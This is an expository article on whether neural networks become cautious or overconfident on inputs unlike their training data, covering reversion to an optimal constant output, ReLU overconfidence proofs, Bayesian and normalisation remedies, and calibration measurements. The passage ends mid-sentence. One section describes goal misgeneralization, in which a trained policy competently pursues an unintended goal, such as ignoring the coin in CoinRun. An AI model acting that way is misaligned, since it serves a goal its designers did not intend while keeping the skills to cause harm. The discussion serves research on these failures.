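# Whether neural networks become cautious or overconfident far from their training data

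## What it means to be far from the training data and to have a default

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers train the network by running it on many examples and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce its errors on them. Training directly constrains the output only on inputs that resemble the examples, but networks in use regularly receive other inputs, such as scans from a hospital whose machines produced none of the training data. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how networks behave on such inputs. The conflict matters more now that language models act through tools over many steps, because a bad output can lead to a deleted file or a mistaken payment.

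In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to read handwritten digits using only upright images, then tested it on images of the digit 6 at increasing rotations. As the rotation increased, the network's average prediction approached a nearly even spread over the ten digits, about 10% each. Their other example is cleaner, because a 6 turned far enough looks like a 9. A network trained on clear photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle showed the same trend when tested on images of cars with increasing noise. An even spread is also the best prediction for someone who has to guess the digit without seeing it.

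In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem that seems to conflict with the experiment. It covers ReLU networks, a common design whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings the probability of one answer as close to 100% as one likes. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance.

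### Loss, confidence and calibration

The loss is a number that measures how bad one output is, given the correct answer, and the training loss is its average over the training examples. A classifier, meaning a network that chooses among fixed options, first produces a raw score for each option, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

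$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling all three raises the top probability to 87%, while shrinking them toward zero brings every probability closer to 33%. Confidence therefore depends on the size of the logits as well as their order, and much of the disagreement is about whether logits grow or shrink as inputs become less like the training data.

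Softmax confidence is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any option. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct option. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) explain in *Beyond Overconfidence* that when a well-calibrated network makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A network is overconfident when its answers are correct less often than its confidence implies. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) computes it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

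$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so underconfidence and overconfidence of the same size give the same score.

A model can become more overconfident even as its confidence falls, if its accuracy falls further. Suppose a classifier averages 95% confidence and 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs, then 70% confidence and 40% accuracy on blurred ones. Its overconfidence has risen from zero to 30 percentage points. Hekler and colleagues found that shifts in the data generally raise image classifiers' confidence relative to their accuracy, though by very different amounts in different models.

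### How an input gets far away

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warned that researchers may believe they have made general progress on OOD data when it holds only in limited cases, and they split the term into four types. A rougher division, by how an input is unusual, is enough for comparing the evidence on caution and overconfidence.

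An input can be numerically far from the training data. Hein and colleagues take an input $x$, a list of numbers, and consider $\alpha x$ as the multiplier $\alpha$ grows without bound. A network that reads bank balances could in principle receive arbitrarily large values. A photograph cannot be far away in this sense because its pixel values have a fixed range, so they note that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

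An input can also lose its recognisable features while staying within the normal numerical range, as the noisy cars did. Kang and colleagues measured this kind of distance by training a second, simpler model to tell training data from test data. Its average estimate, the OOD score, is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the model separates them perfectly. As the researchers acknowledge, a high score doesn't always mean the network will perform badly. If the training set had cars of every colour and the test set had only red cars, the score would be high because the sets are easy to tell apart, but the network would probably handle the red cars well.

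An input that looks strange to a person may still resemble the training data in the features the network uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier may answer confidently if the picture happens to contain the features that separate cats from dogs, since its training didn't require it to learn any others. The paper also warns against treating uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity, because a 50-50 answer can be correct for an ambiguous picture of an animal that comes from the training distribution.

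An input can also differ from the training data by combining familiar parts in new ways. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes shifts that introduce new features from shifts in the correlations among existing ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, where the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training and moved it afterwards. The coin and the obstacles looked the same as in training, and only their arrangement was new.

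Systems that act can end up far from their training data in more ways. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes in the starting state, the observations, the way the environment responds to actions, and the rewards. Language models train on so much text that it is hard to establish that any input is OOD. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem with a toy model trained only on machine-written stories without typos and then tested on stories with typos. That check is hardly possible for a commercial model trained on much of the internet. Agents built on such models will probably encounter new combinations of ordinary inputs, such as files and e-mails, more often than any other kind of unfamiliar input.

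### The optimal constant solution

Suppose a network had to give the same output whatever the input. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the output that would then do best on the training data. For $N$ training labels $y_i$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, Kang and colleagues define it as

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

The formula for this constant uses only the labels. Reversion means that a network's outputs move toward the constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant's form depends on the loss function.

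For cross-entropy, let $q_k$ be the share of training labels in class $k$ and let the constant output give that class probability $p_k$. The average loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k+\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Only the last sum on the right-hand side depends on $p$. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $p_k=q_k$ for every class. The best constant prediction is therefore the label frequencies.

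For squared error, the best constant prediction $f$ is the mean label $\bar{y}$, because the average of $(f-y_i)^2$ has the derivative $2(f-\bar{y})$, which is zero at $f=\bar{y}$. A network trained this way to estimate ages from faces therefore has the average age as its default, and that output doesn't indicate any uncertainty.

A network can express doubt about a number if it outputs both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which together describe a bell curve of possible values. The Gaussian loss for one label is, up to constants, $\log\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. If the training labels have variance $s^2$, the average loss of a constant output is

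$$\log\sigma^2+\frac{s^2+(\bar{y}-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Setting $\mu=\bar{y}$ removes the squared gap, and the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ is then zero at $\sigma^2=s^2$. The default curve is therefore as wide as the spread of ages in the whole training set, which is usually much wider than the right curve for one clear face.

The default also depends on what the network learns to predict. In one of Kang and colleagues' tasks, the reward is 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a network is trained to predict these rewards with squared error and there are ten equally common classes, its default prediction is 0 for abstaining and $(1-9\times4)/10=-3.5$ for naming any particular class, so its default favours abstaining. An ordinary classifier for the same pictures is never trained with abstaining as a correct label, so its default still favours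 naming a class.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" describes the optimal constant solution (OCS) as the maximally cautious prediction. This is true when labels are split evenly over ten classes and the OCS gives each class 10%, but it is not true in general. If a classifier is trained on scans of 99 healthy patients for every one with a tumour, its OCS is "healthy" with 99% confidence. Always predicting 50-50 would give a much higher average loss, 0.69 compared with 0.056. If this network reverts completely to the OCS on a scan too corrupted to read, it will predict "healthy" with 99% confidence. If half the patients with corrupted scans have tumours, that prediction will be right only half the time.

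Some evidence from image data supports this worry. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on an image collection whose largest class has 100 times as many pictures as its smallest. When the detectors missed an OOD picture, the network tended to put it in one of the common classes. The researchers' explanation is that common classes take up more of the network's internal space. A picture can land in that space without the network's probabilities coming close to the label frequencies, so the result doesn't demonstrate reversion.

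### Other meanings of "default"

People also use "default" for the behaviour that companies train into language models for uncertain situations. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants them to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, control side effects and express uncertainty. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, though the preface acknowledges that the models' behaviour might not always match. Such behaviour is a learned response that appears only if something in the input triggers it, and an unfamiliar situation may not. The OCS needs no such trigger, but it doesn't resemble a clarifying question. For a model trained only to predict the next word, the best constant output is the frequency of each word in the training text, with "the" near the top.

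Whether doing nothing is cautious depends on the situation. A cautious action limits the worst outcome. Abstaining, stopping or asking for help will often do that, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another leaves them split between the two. The cautious course may then be to finish the transfer or undo it. Askell and Carlsmith make a related point about answering questions. They hold that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and count excessive caution as a real risk.

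### What can happen in a new situation

A network sometimes handles an unfamiliar input correctly. When it does not, it may revert to its default, or it may confidently give an arbitrary answer, assigning high probability to an option that nothing in its training makes correct. If one label is much more common than the others in the training data, both behaviors can produce the same output on a single input, such as 99% for that label. Comparing many unfamiliar inputs helps distinguish them, because under reversion the outputs become similar to one another and to the label frequencies, while arbitrary outputs can keep varying with the input.

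Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, attribute both patterns to one failure. A network that has not learned the rule behind the data either extends the last straight piece of its function indefinitely or falls back on a constant, and both are wrong. They expect runaway outputs from networks that predict unbounded numbers from a few inputs and lack the normalisation layers that keep internal signals in range. They expect reversion where inputs have many dimensions and softmax or normalisation bounds the outputs. This division is useful, but softmax cannot be what causes reversion, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues is about softmax probabilities, which can approach 1 even though they are bounded. Rocha and colleagues also suggest that reversion is in one respect more dangerous, since a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme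 one.

Goal misgeneralization is a different kind of failure, in which a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In CoinRun, the policy still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently. Langosco and colleagues argue that the competent failure might be more dangerous, because incompetence causes accidents, whereas an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. An alarm triggered by low confidence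 would probably miss goal misgeneralization, since training rewarded the individual moves.

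## Proofs about outputs at extreme distance

The proofs on this subject all concern the limit of a network's output as its input moves further and further from the training data. Hein and colleagues showed that ordinary ReLU networks approach full confidence in one answer. Other researchers have since shown that some designs approach outputs that favor no answer, and that the outputs of others stay within bounds that may or may not be cautious.

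### Why a ReLU network consists of flat pieces

Each ReLU unit receives a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit is on when this number is positive and off when it is not. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, and a long chain of such steps collapses into one:

$$f(x)=Vx+a$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of logits, $V$ is a matrix with one row for each option, and $a$ is a list of constants. Mathematicians call such a function affine. With a single input, its graph is a straight line.

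A simple network has two units, which output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, and a final layer that takes three times the first minus twice the second. Below $x=0$ both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 2 only the first is on, and the output is $3x$. Above 2 both are on, and the output is $x+4$. The graph bends once for each unit, at $x=0$ and $x=2$, and is a straight line for all $x$ above 2.

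With more inputs, the bends become flat boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and the network computes one affine function in each. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is convex, which means a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hein and colleagues note that the same description fits networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling, so it covers many image classifiers.

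Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ traces a ray that starts at the origin and passes through $x$. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the ray can't return to a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so from some multiplier $\beta$ onward the ray stays in a single region that extends to infinity. Beyond $\beta$, every logit changes linearly with $\alpha$.

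### From flat pieces to certainty

The theorem requires only that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region. Then, for almost every input $x$, the softmax probability of some option at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

1. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the logit of option $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of the final region's matrix. The number $v_k\cdot x$ is the slope of that logit along the ray.

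2. Let $k^*$ be the option with the steepest upward slope. Two options $l$ and $m$ can tie only if $(v_l-v_m)\cdot x=0$. Since the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat slice of the space with no volume. That is why the theorem covers "almost every" input.

3. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the winning logit gives

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{\alpha (v_l-v_{k^*})\cdot x\,+\,a_l-a_{k^*}}}$$

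Every $(v_l-v_{k^*})\cdot x$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability approaches 1.

Suppose a network has one input and two options, with logits $0.3x$ and $0.1x+1$. The gap between them is $0.2x-1$. At $x=5$ the logits are equal and the confidence is 50%. At $x=20$ the gap is 3 and the confidence is 95%, and at $x=50$ the gap is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%. If all the training data lay between 0 and 10, the network would be at most 73% confident within that range but almost certain far outside it.

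Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant anyway. The condition fails, for example, in a region where every unit in some layer is off. $V$ is then zero, so its rows are identical and the output is constant. The theorem doesn't apply to rays that end in such a region.

The theorem can also hold when only some of the input features grow. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) proved a version in which a single feature goes to infinity while the others stay fixed, under somewhat stronger conditions on $V$. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to any group of features with a short argument. The fixed features add a constant to each first-layer unit, which can be absorbed into that unit's bias, leaving an ordinary ReLU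 network of the growing features. In that paper's application, the inputs are a brain scan and a time. The scan's pixel values are bounded, but a doctor may well ask about a date later than any in the data, so the theorem has some practical relevance.

### Rescaling the logits and replacing the units

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, after training. In the example above, $T=10$ lowers the confidence at $x=50$ from 99.99% to 71%, but the confidence climbs back to 99.99% by $x=455$. Any fixed temperature only increases the distance at which the network becomes overconfident. With two options, it also never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so a confidence threshold can't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs any better than before. Hein and colleagues conclude that fixing the problem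 requires changing the architecture. Their training method, which teaches a network to give low confidence on noise images, can increase the multiplier needed to reach near-certainty, but the theorem still applies to the resulting network.

They also proved that another kind of network does the opposite. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training examples $x_l$:

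$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Each term is a bump centred on one training example, with height $\alpha_{kl}$ and a width set by $\gamma$. Far from all the examples, every bump has faded to almost nothing, all the logits are close to zero, and softmax gives each of the $K$ options a probability near $1/K$. The theorem specifies how far is far enough. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

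$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference in bump heights between any two options. With ten options, $\gamma=1$ and $A=100$, every probability lies between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond about 2.6.

This limit gives equal probability to every class regardless of the training labels, so it matches the optimal constant solution only when the labels are evenly split. Adding a constant to each logit would make the network approach the probabilities those constants imply. A designer can therefore make an RBF network fall back on either equal probabilities or the label frequencies.

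### How soon the straight lines begin

Because a ReLU network has a finite number of regions, it must eventually become affine, but the last bend could lie a very long way out. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies where that bend occurs in an idealised network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. A function called the neural tangent kernel describes the training of such a network exactly. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another.

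The output of a two-layer network trained with squared error provably approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. The remaining error in its slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary finite networks, the output became nearly straight almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to the predictions explained more than 99% of their variation.

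A ReLU network trained on a curve usually becomes inaccurate soon after the data stops. Rocha and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ on the range from −3 to 3. The slope at the right edge is about 6, so the network continues along roughly $6x-9$. At $x=6$ that gives 27, while the right answer is 36, and the error keeps growing as $x$ increases.

When the true relation is itself linear, however, a straight continuation is correct, so high confidence far from the data is not always overconfidence. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training examples and they cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to positive values, the error outside the data rose sharply. They connect this with misleading correlations in ordinary data. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, some combinations of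 features are missing from the training set, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in those directions.

Most language models don't use plain ReLU units. Many use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other, or a close relative. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 GELU units on $x^2$ and found that it grows in both directions, even though each unit flattens out in one. Some units have positive input weights and others negative ones, and each group dominates on its own side. At $x=200$ and $x=-200$ the outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct value is 40,000. Of 15 networks they trained at various widths, 14 grew in both directions. In the other, all the input weights had ended up positive, so every unit approached zero on the left and the output settled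 at a constant. That network is a small real example of the flat region that Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover.

### Treating the weights as uncertain

An ordinary neural network has one value for each weight, although many other values would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. Far from the data, weight settings that agree on the training examples can disagree, so one would expect the average to be less confident.

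Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for classifiers with two options. Such a classifier needs only one logit, the gap between the options. If the weights follow a bell curve, the gap at input $x$ has a mean $m(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$, and a standard approximation gives the confidence as $1/(1+e^{-|z(x)|})$, with

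$$z(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}$$

Along a ray, the mean gap eventually grows in proportion to the distance. The distance also multiplies the uncertainty about the weights, so the standard deviation grows at the same rate. The two growth rates cancel, so $z$ approaches a fixed number and the confidence levels off below 100%. This requires a distribution over only the last layer's weights. The method can also leave the boundary between the two answers unchanged, without reducing accuracy.

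How far below 100% the confidence levels off depends on how uncertain the weights are. If the slope of 0.2 in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 83%. With a standard deviation of 0.1 the limit is 96%, and with 0.02 it is above 99.9999%, which is too high to be of practical help. An engineer can lower the limit by assuming more uncertainty about the weights, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also lowers confidence on and around the training data, where high confidence was justified.

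The same three researchers later removed this weakness in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2021) by adding a random function to the network's output. The function has a mean of zero and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator of $z$ now grows faster than the numerator, so $z$ shrinks towards zero and the probability of each of the $C$ options approaches $1/C$. They can add the function after training, and it doesn't change the mean output. It has almost no effect close to the data, so they also apply it to the network's internal layers to improve its uncertainty at moderate distances.

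People often approximate the Bayesian average with less computation by training several networks separately (an ensemble) or by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Ulmer and Cinà proved that four common uncertainty measures computed from such collections settle at fixed values as a feature grows, so moving even further from the data no longer raises them. The fixed value need not indicate high confidence. If each of five networks becomes certain of one answer, and four of them agree, the average gives that answer 80%. The ensemble's confidence at great distance is then the share of networks that chose the answer, which is useful only if the networks happen to disagree rather than all continuing the same trend.

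The fuller Bayesian methods are not widely used because they require too much computation. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, explains that good approximations are too computationally demanding for large networks, while less demanding ones lose much of the benefit. He proposes varying the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the outputs on the training data unchanged. He reports that this method achieves state-of-the-art calibration and out-of-distribution detection on large models.

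### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which most modern language models use in some form, takes the values $z_1,\dots,z_n$ at one layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\tilde z_j=\frac{z_j-\mu}{s}$$

The values 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Multiplying an input by a huge number therefore makes almost no difference after this step, so the growth that Hein and colleagues' proof relies on stops there.

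It follows that any one network with such a layer has some upper limit on its outputs. The harder problem is whether training keeps that limit reasonable, since the later layers could have enormous weights. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied this with the same idealisation of infinite width that Xu and colleagues used. In that setting, the trained network's output at $x$, averaged over the random weights it might have started from, is

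$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. The prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel's values between the new input $x$ and each training input. In fully connected networks without normalisation, those values can grow without limit as $x$ grows, and the researchers proved that for some training sets the expected output does too. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds $\Theta(x,x)$ for every input. This bounds the kernel's values between $x$ and the training inputs, and therefore the prediction.

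The main theorem covers only squared-error training of a network with one numerical output, run until the loss stops falling. The limit it gives grows with the number of training examples and may be far above anything the network would produce. This limit applies to an average over random starting weights, so it doesn't directly bound an individual trained network.

Their Proposition 3.4 shows that the architecture alone is not enough for the guarantee. A training set may leave some combinations of weights free, so they can be arbitrarily large without raising the training loss. Networks with layer normalisation that fit the data equally well can therefore produce outputs of any size. The guarantee holds because gradient descent, starting from small random weights, doesn't reach those extreme settings. The theorem doesn't cover networks that were trained differently or whose weights were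 edited after training.

Small finite networks behaved as the theory predicts. On one-dimensional curves, networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it quickly levelled off. The researchers also trained networks on proteins with a small surface area to predict a structural property, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the large proteins, compared with 31% for those without, though the two did about equally well on small proteins. This is evidence of smaller errors, but it doesn't measure confidence, because these networks output a single number.

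Bounded outputs can still be highly confident. With two options, a logit gap of 10 gives 99.995% confidence. Layer normalisation over 4,096 values produces a vector of length 64, the square root of 4,096. If the final layer's weights for two options differ by a vector of length 0.2, the gap can reach 12.8, which gives 99.9997% confidence. A language model chooses among far more options, so it needs a larger gap, but not much larger. If 100,000 other words all have the same logit, the top word reaches 99% with a gap of about 16.

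The level at which an output settles needn't be a sensible default either. Rocha and colleagues also trained a network of sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Neither value is close to the optimal constant solution, which was the mean label of 3 if the training points were evenly spread.

Ziomek and colleagues suggest a connection with the reversion that Kang and colleagues observed. When inputs have very many dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is roughly constant over a wide range of moderately sized inputs, many of them unlike the training data, so the prediction barely changes from one such input to the next. This would explain why outputs become constant at moderate distances, but it doesn't establish that the constant is the optimal one.

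### What the proofs can show for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and look up a stored vector for each one. A prompt can't be scaled up the way a numeric input can, so the ray in Hein and colleagues' proof has no counterpart in a prompt. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that reasoning about limits is unavailable for such discrete inputs. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many prompts, so the logit gap must have a maximum. Knowing this is almost useless, since that maximum could easily be 20.

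Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit this problem because every block contains a small feed-forward network with the same geometry. They are right about the formula each block computes, but in many designs a normalisation layer comes directly before the feed-forward network. This layer limits the size of the network's inputs, so they never reach the far ends of its unbounded regions. A transformer can still continue a trend wrongly within that limited space, but Hein and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect certainty when it does.

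General results on normalisation support the same conclusion but do not settle it. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that when the values entering a normalisation layer vary widely, the layer reduces how strongly the output can respond to changes in the input. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gives direct evidence from GPT-2 models. After layer normalisation was removed, with further training to compensate, the models were clearly overconfident, and their expected calibration error was 0.034, up from 0.02 or less. This was partly because a handful of "confidence neurons" in the last block, which adjust how confident the model is, depend on normalisation and had little effect without it. So normalisation helps to regulate confidence in a transformer, at least on ordinary text. The experiment did not test whether those neurons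 respond properly to unfamiliar text.

A prompt can grow very long. At each layer, a transformer's attention mechanism scores every token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average information from the tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that with a finite vocabulary these scores stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $D$, no token among $n$ can receive a weight above $e^{D}/n$. For $D=5$, one token can receive at most 15% of the weight in a prompt of a thousand tokens, and 0.15% in a prompt of a hundred thousand. As the prompt grows, attention must spread out towards an even average. In an experiment with a model trained on sets of up to 16 items, the attention weights did spread out as the sets became larger.

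This resembles reversion, but it happens in the attention weights inside the network rather than in its output. The average still depends on which tokens the prompt contains, and later layers may turn it into a confident answer. Attention also need not spread out if engineers make it sharper for longer prompts. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) analyses a model with randomly placed tokens and finds a critical rate for increasing sharpness with prompt length. Below that rate, attention averages over ever more tokens, and above it, attention collapses onto the single token closest to the query.

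### What the training data leaves undetermined

All these proofs assume a particular architecture. Other theoretical work starts from the training data and examines whether it could ever determine the right behaviour outside its range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that perfect behaviour on the training data need not constrain behaviour elsewhere.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make this precise. Take two processes that could have produced the data, whose values differ by a typical amount $\varepsilon$ inside the training range and by any amount outside it. Suppose there are $n$ observations with random noise of standard deviation $s$. For any method of deciding which process was at work, its success rate in the less favourable of the two cases is at most

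$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $s=0.1$, a hundred observations allow a success rate of at most 52%, barely better than a coin toss, and ten thousand allow 69%. Checking a model on held-out data from the same range doesn't get around this, since such a check is one of the methods the proposition covers. A million observations would lift the ceiling to nearly 100%, so the result has force only while noise drowns out the difference. Observations from just beyond the edge can help much more, because the two processes begin to separate there.

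Their main example has no noise. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the sine wave is almost identical to a polynomial of degree nine, but outside that range the wave keeps oscillating while the polynomial diverges. An ordinary network trained on the sine wave had an error of 0.3% inside the range and 156% outside it. The same architecture, trained on the same data but given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the range. The difference came from the assumption, which the researchers had built into the inputs, that the pattern repeats.

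Pretraining, the earlier training of a model on large amounts of other data, can also supply such an assumption. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, data from the sine wave, and it continued the wave with an error of about 9%. When they gave it data from the polynomial, it again produced a sine wave, and its error against the true polynomial was nearly 100%. The model defaulted to a familiar pattern, not a particularly cautious one. Language models are also heavily pretrained and might behave similarly, though forecasting curves is very different from answering questions.

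The theory also counts against treating distance as a measure of ignorance. Rocha and colleagues tested models on a wave pattern spreading out from a centre, using training data that partly revealed the pattern's exact rule. Someone who had found the rule could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Ensembles of networks answered those questions confidently and wrongly, while methods that measure uncertainty by distance rated them the most uncertain. A system that became cautious on every distant input would have avoided the ensembles' errors, but it would also have declined to answer the questions that the training data had already settled.

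## Measurements on image and text classifiers

The proofs concern limits that few real inputs approach. A classifier is more likely to receive a photograph of the wrong subject or text in an unfamiliar style. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) recorded softmax confidence on such inputs in vision, text and speech, and found that it was usually lower than on familiar ones. They summarise each comparison with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, for which guessing would give 50%. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the AUROC was 95% against pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes and 97% against random noise.

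Confidence could be lower on unfamiliar inputs and still be high. The same classifier averaged 72% confidence on the scenes and 77% on the noise, while an even spread over ten classes would give each 10%. A classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With ten classes, if one logit exceeds nine equal ones by 3.2, its class gets a probability of 73%. They conclude that softmax confidence is misleading as a direct measure of how likely an answer is to be right, but useful for ranking inputs.

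The results for text varied with how different the new text was. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews averaged 62% confidence on product reviews, fairly close to the 50% minimum for two options. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles averaged 93% confidence on weblogs, with an AUROC of only 61%. The researchers point out that weblogs are unusually close in style to newspapers.

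In one speech experiment, distorting the recordings raised the network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Lower confidence would have reflected little extra error, so confidence was a poor guide to whether a recording was unfamiliar. A separate module trained to recognise distorted recordings raised the average AUROC for detecting them from 80% to 97%.

### Measuring the distance to the constant

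Kang and colleagues used eight datasets to test a broader hypothesis, that a network's whole output moves toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) whatever the training loss. Some of the changes at test time were artificial, such as noise in the CIFAR-10 photographs and blur in pictures of faces. Others were natural, such as a switch from photographs of everyday objects to sketches and artistic renditions of them, or from some breeds of dog to others. In the medical dataset, the test pictures of skin lesions came from patients in different countries.

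The networks performed three kinds of task. Ordinary classifiers minimised cross-entropy. Networks that predicted the reward for each possible answer minimised squared error. Networks that estimated a number, such as a person's age, produced a bell curve and minimised the Gaussian loss. DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified Amazon reviews, the only text dataset.

For each test set, the researchers compared two numbers. One was the OOD score, which rises as the test set becomes easier to tell apart from the training data. For images, they computed it from the features of a separate, already trained network, so it did not depend on the network under test. The other was the average distance between the network's outputs and the OCS. For classifiers and bell curves, they measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

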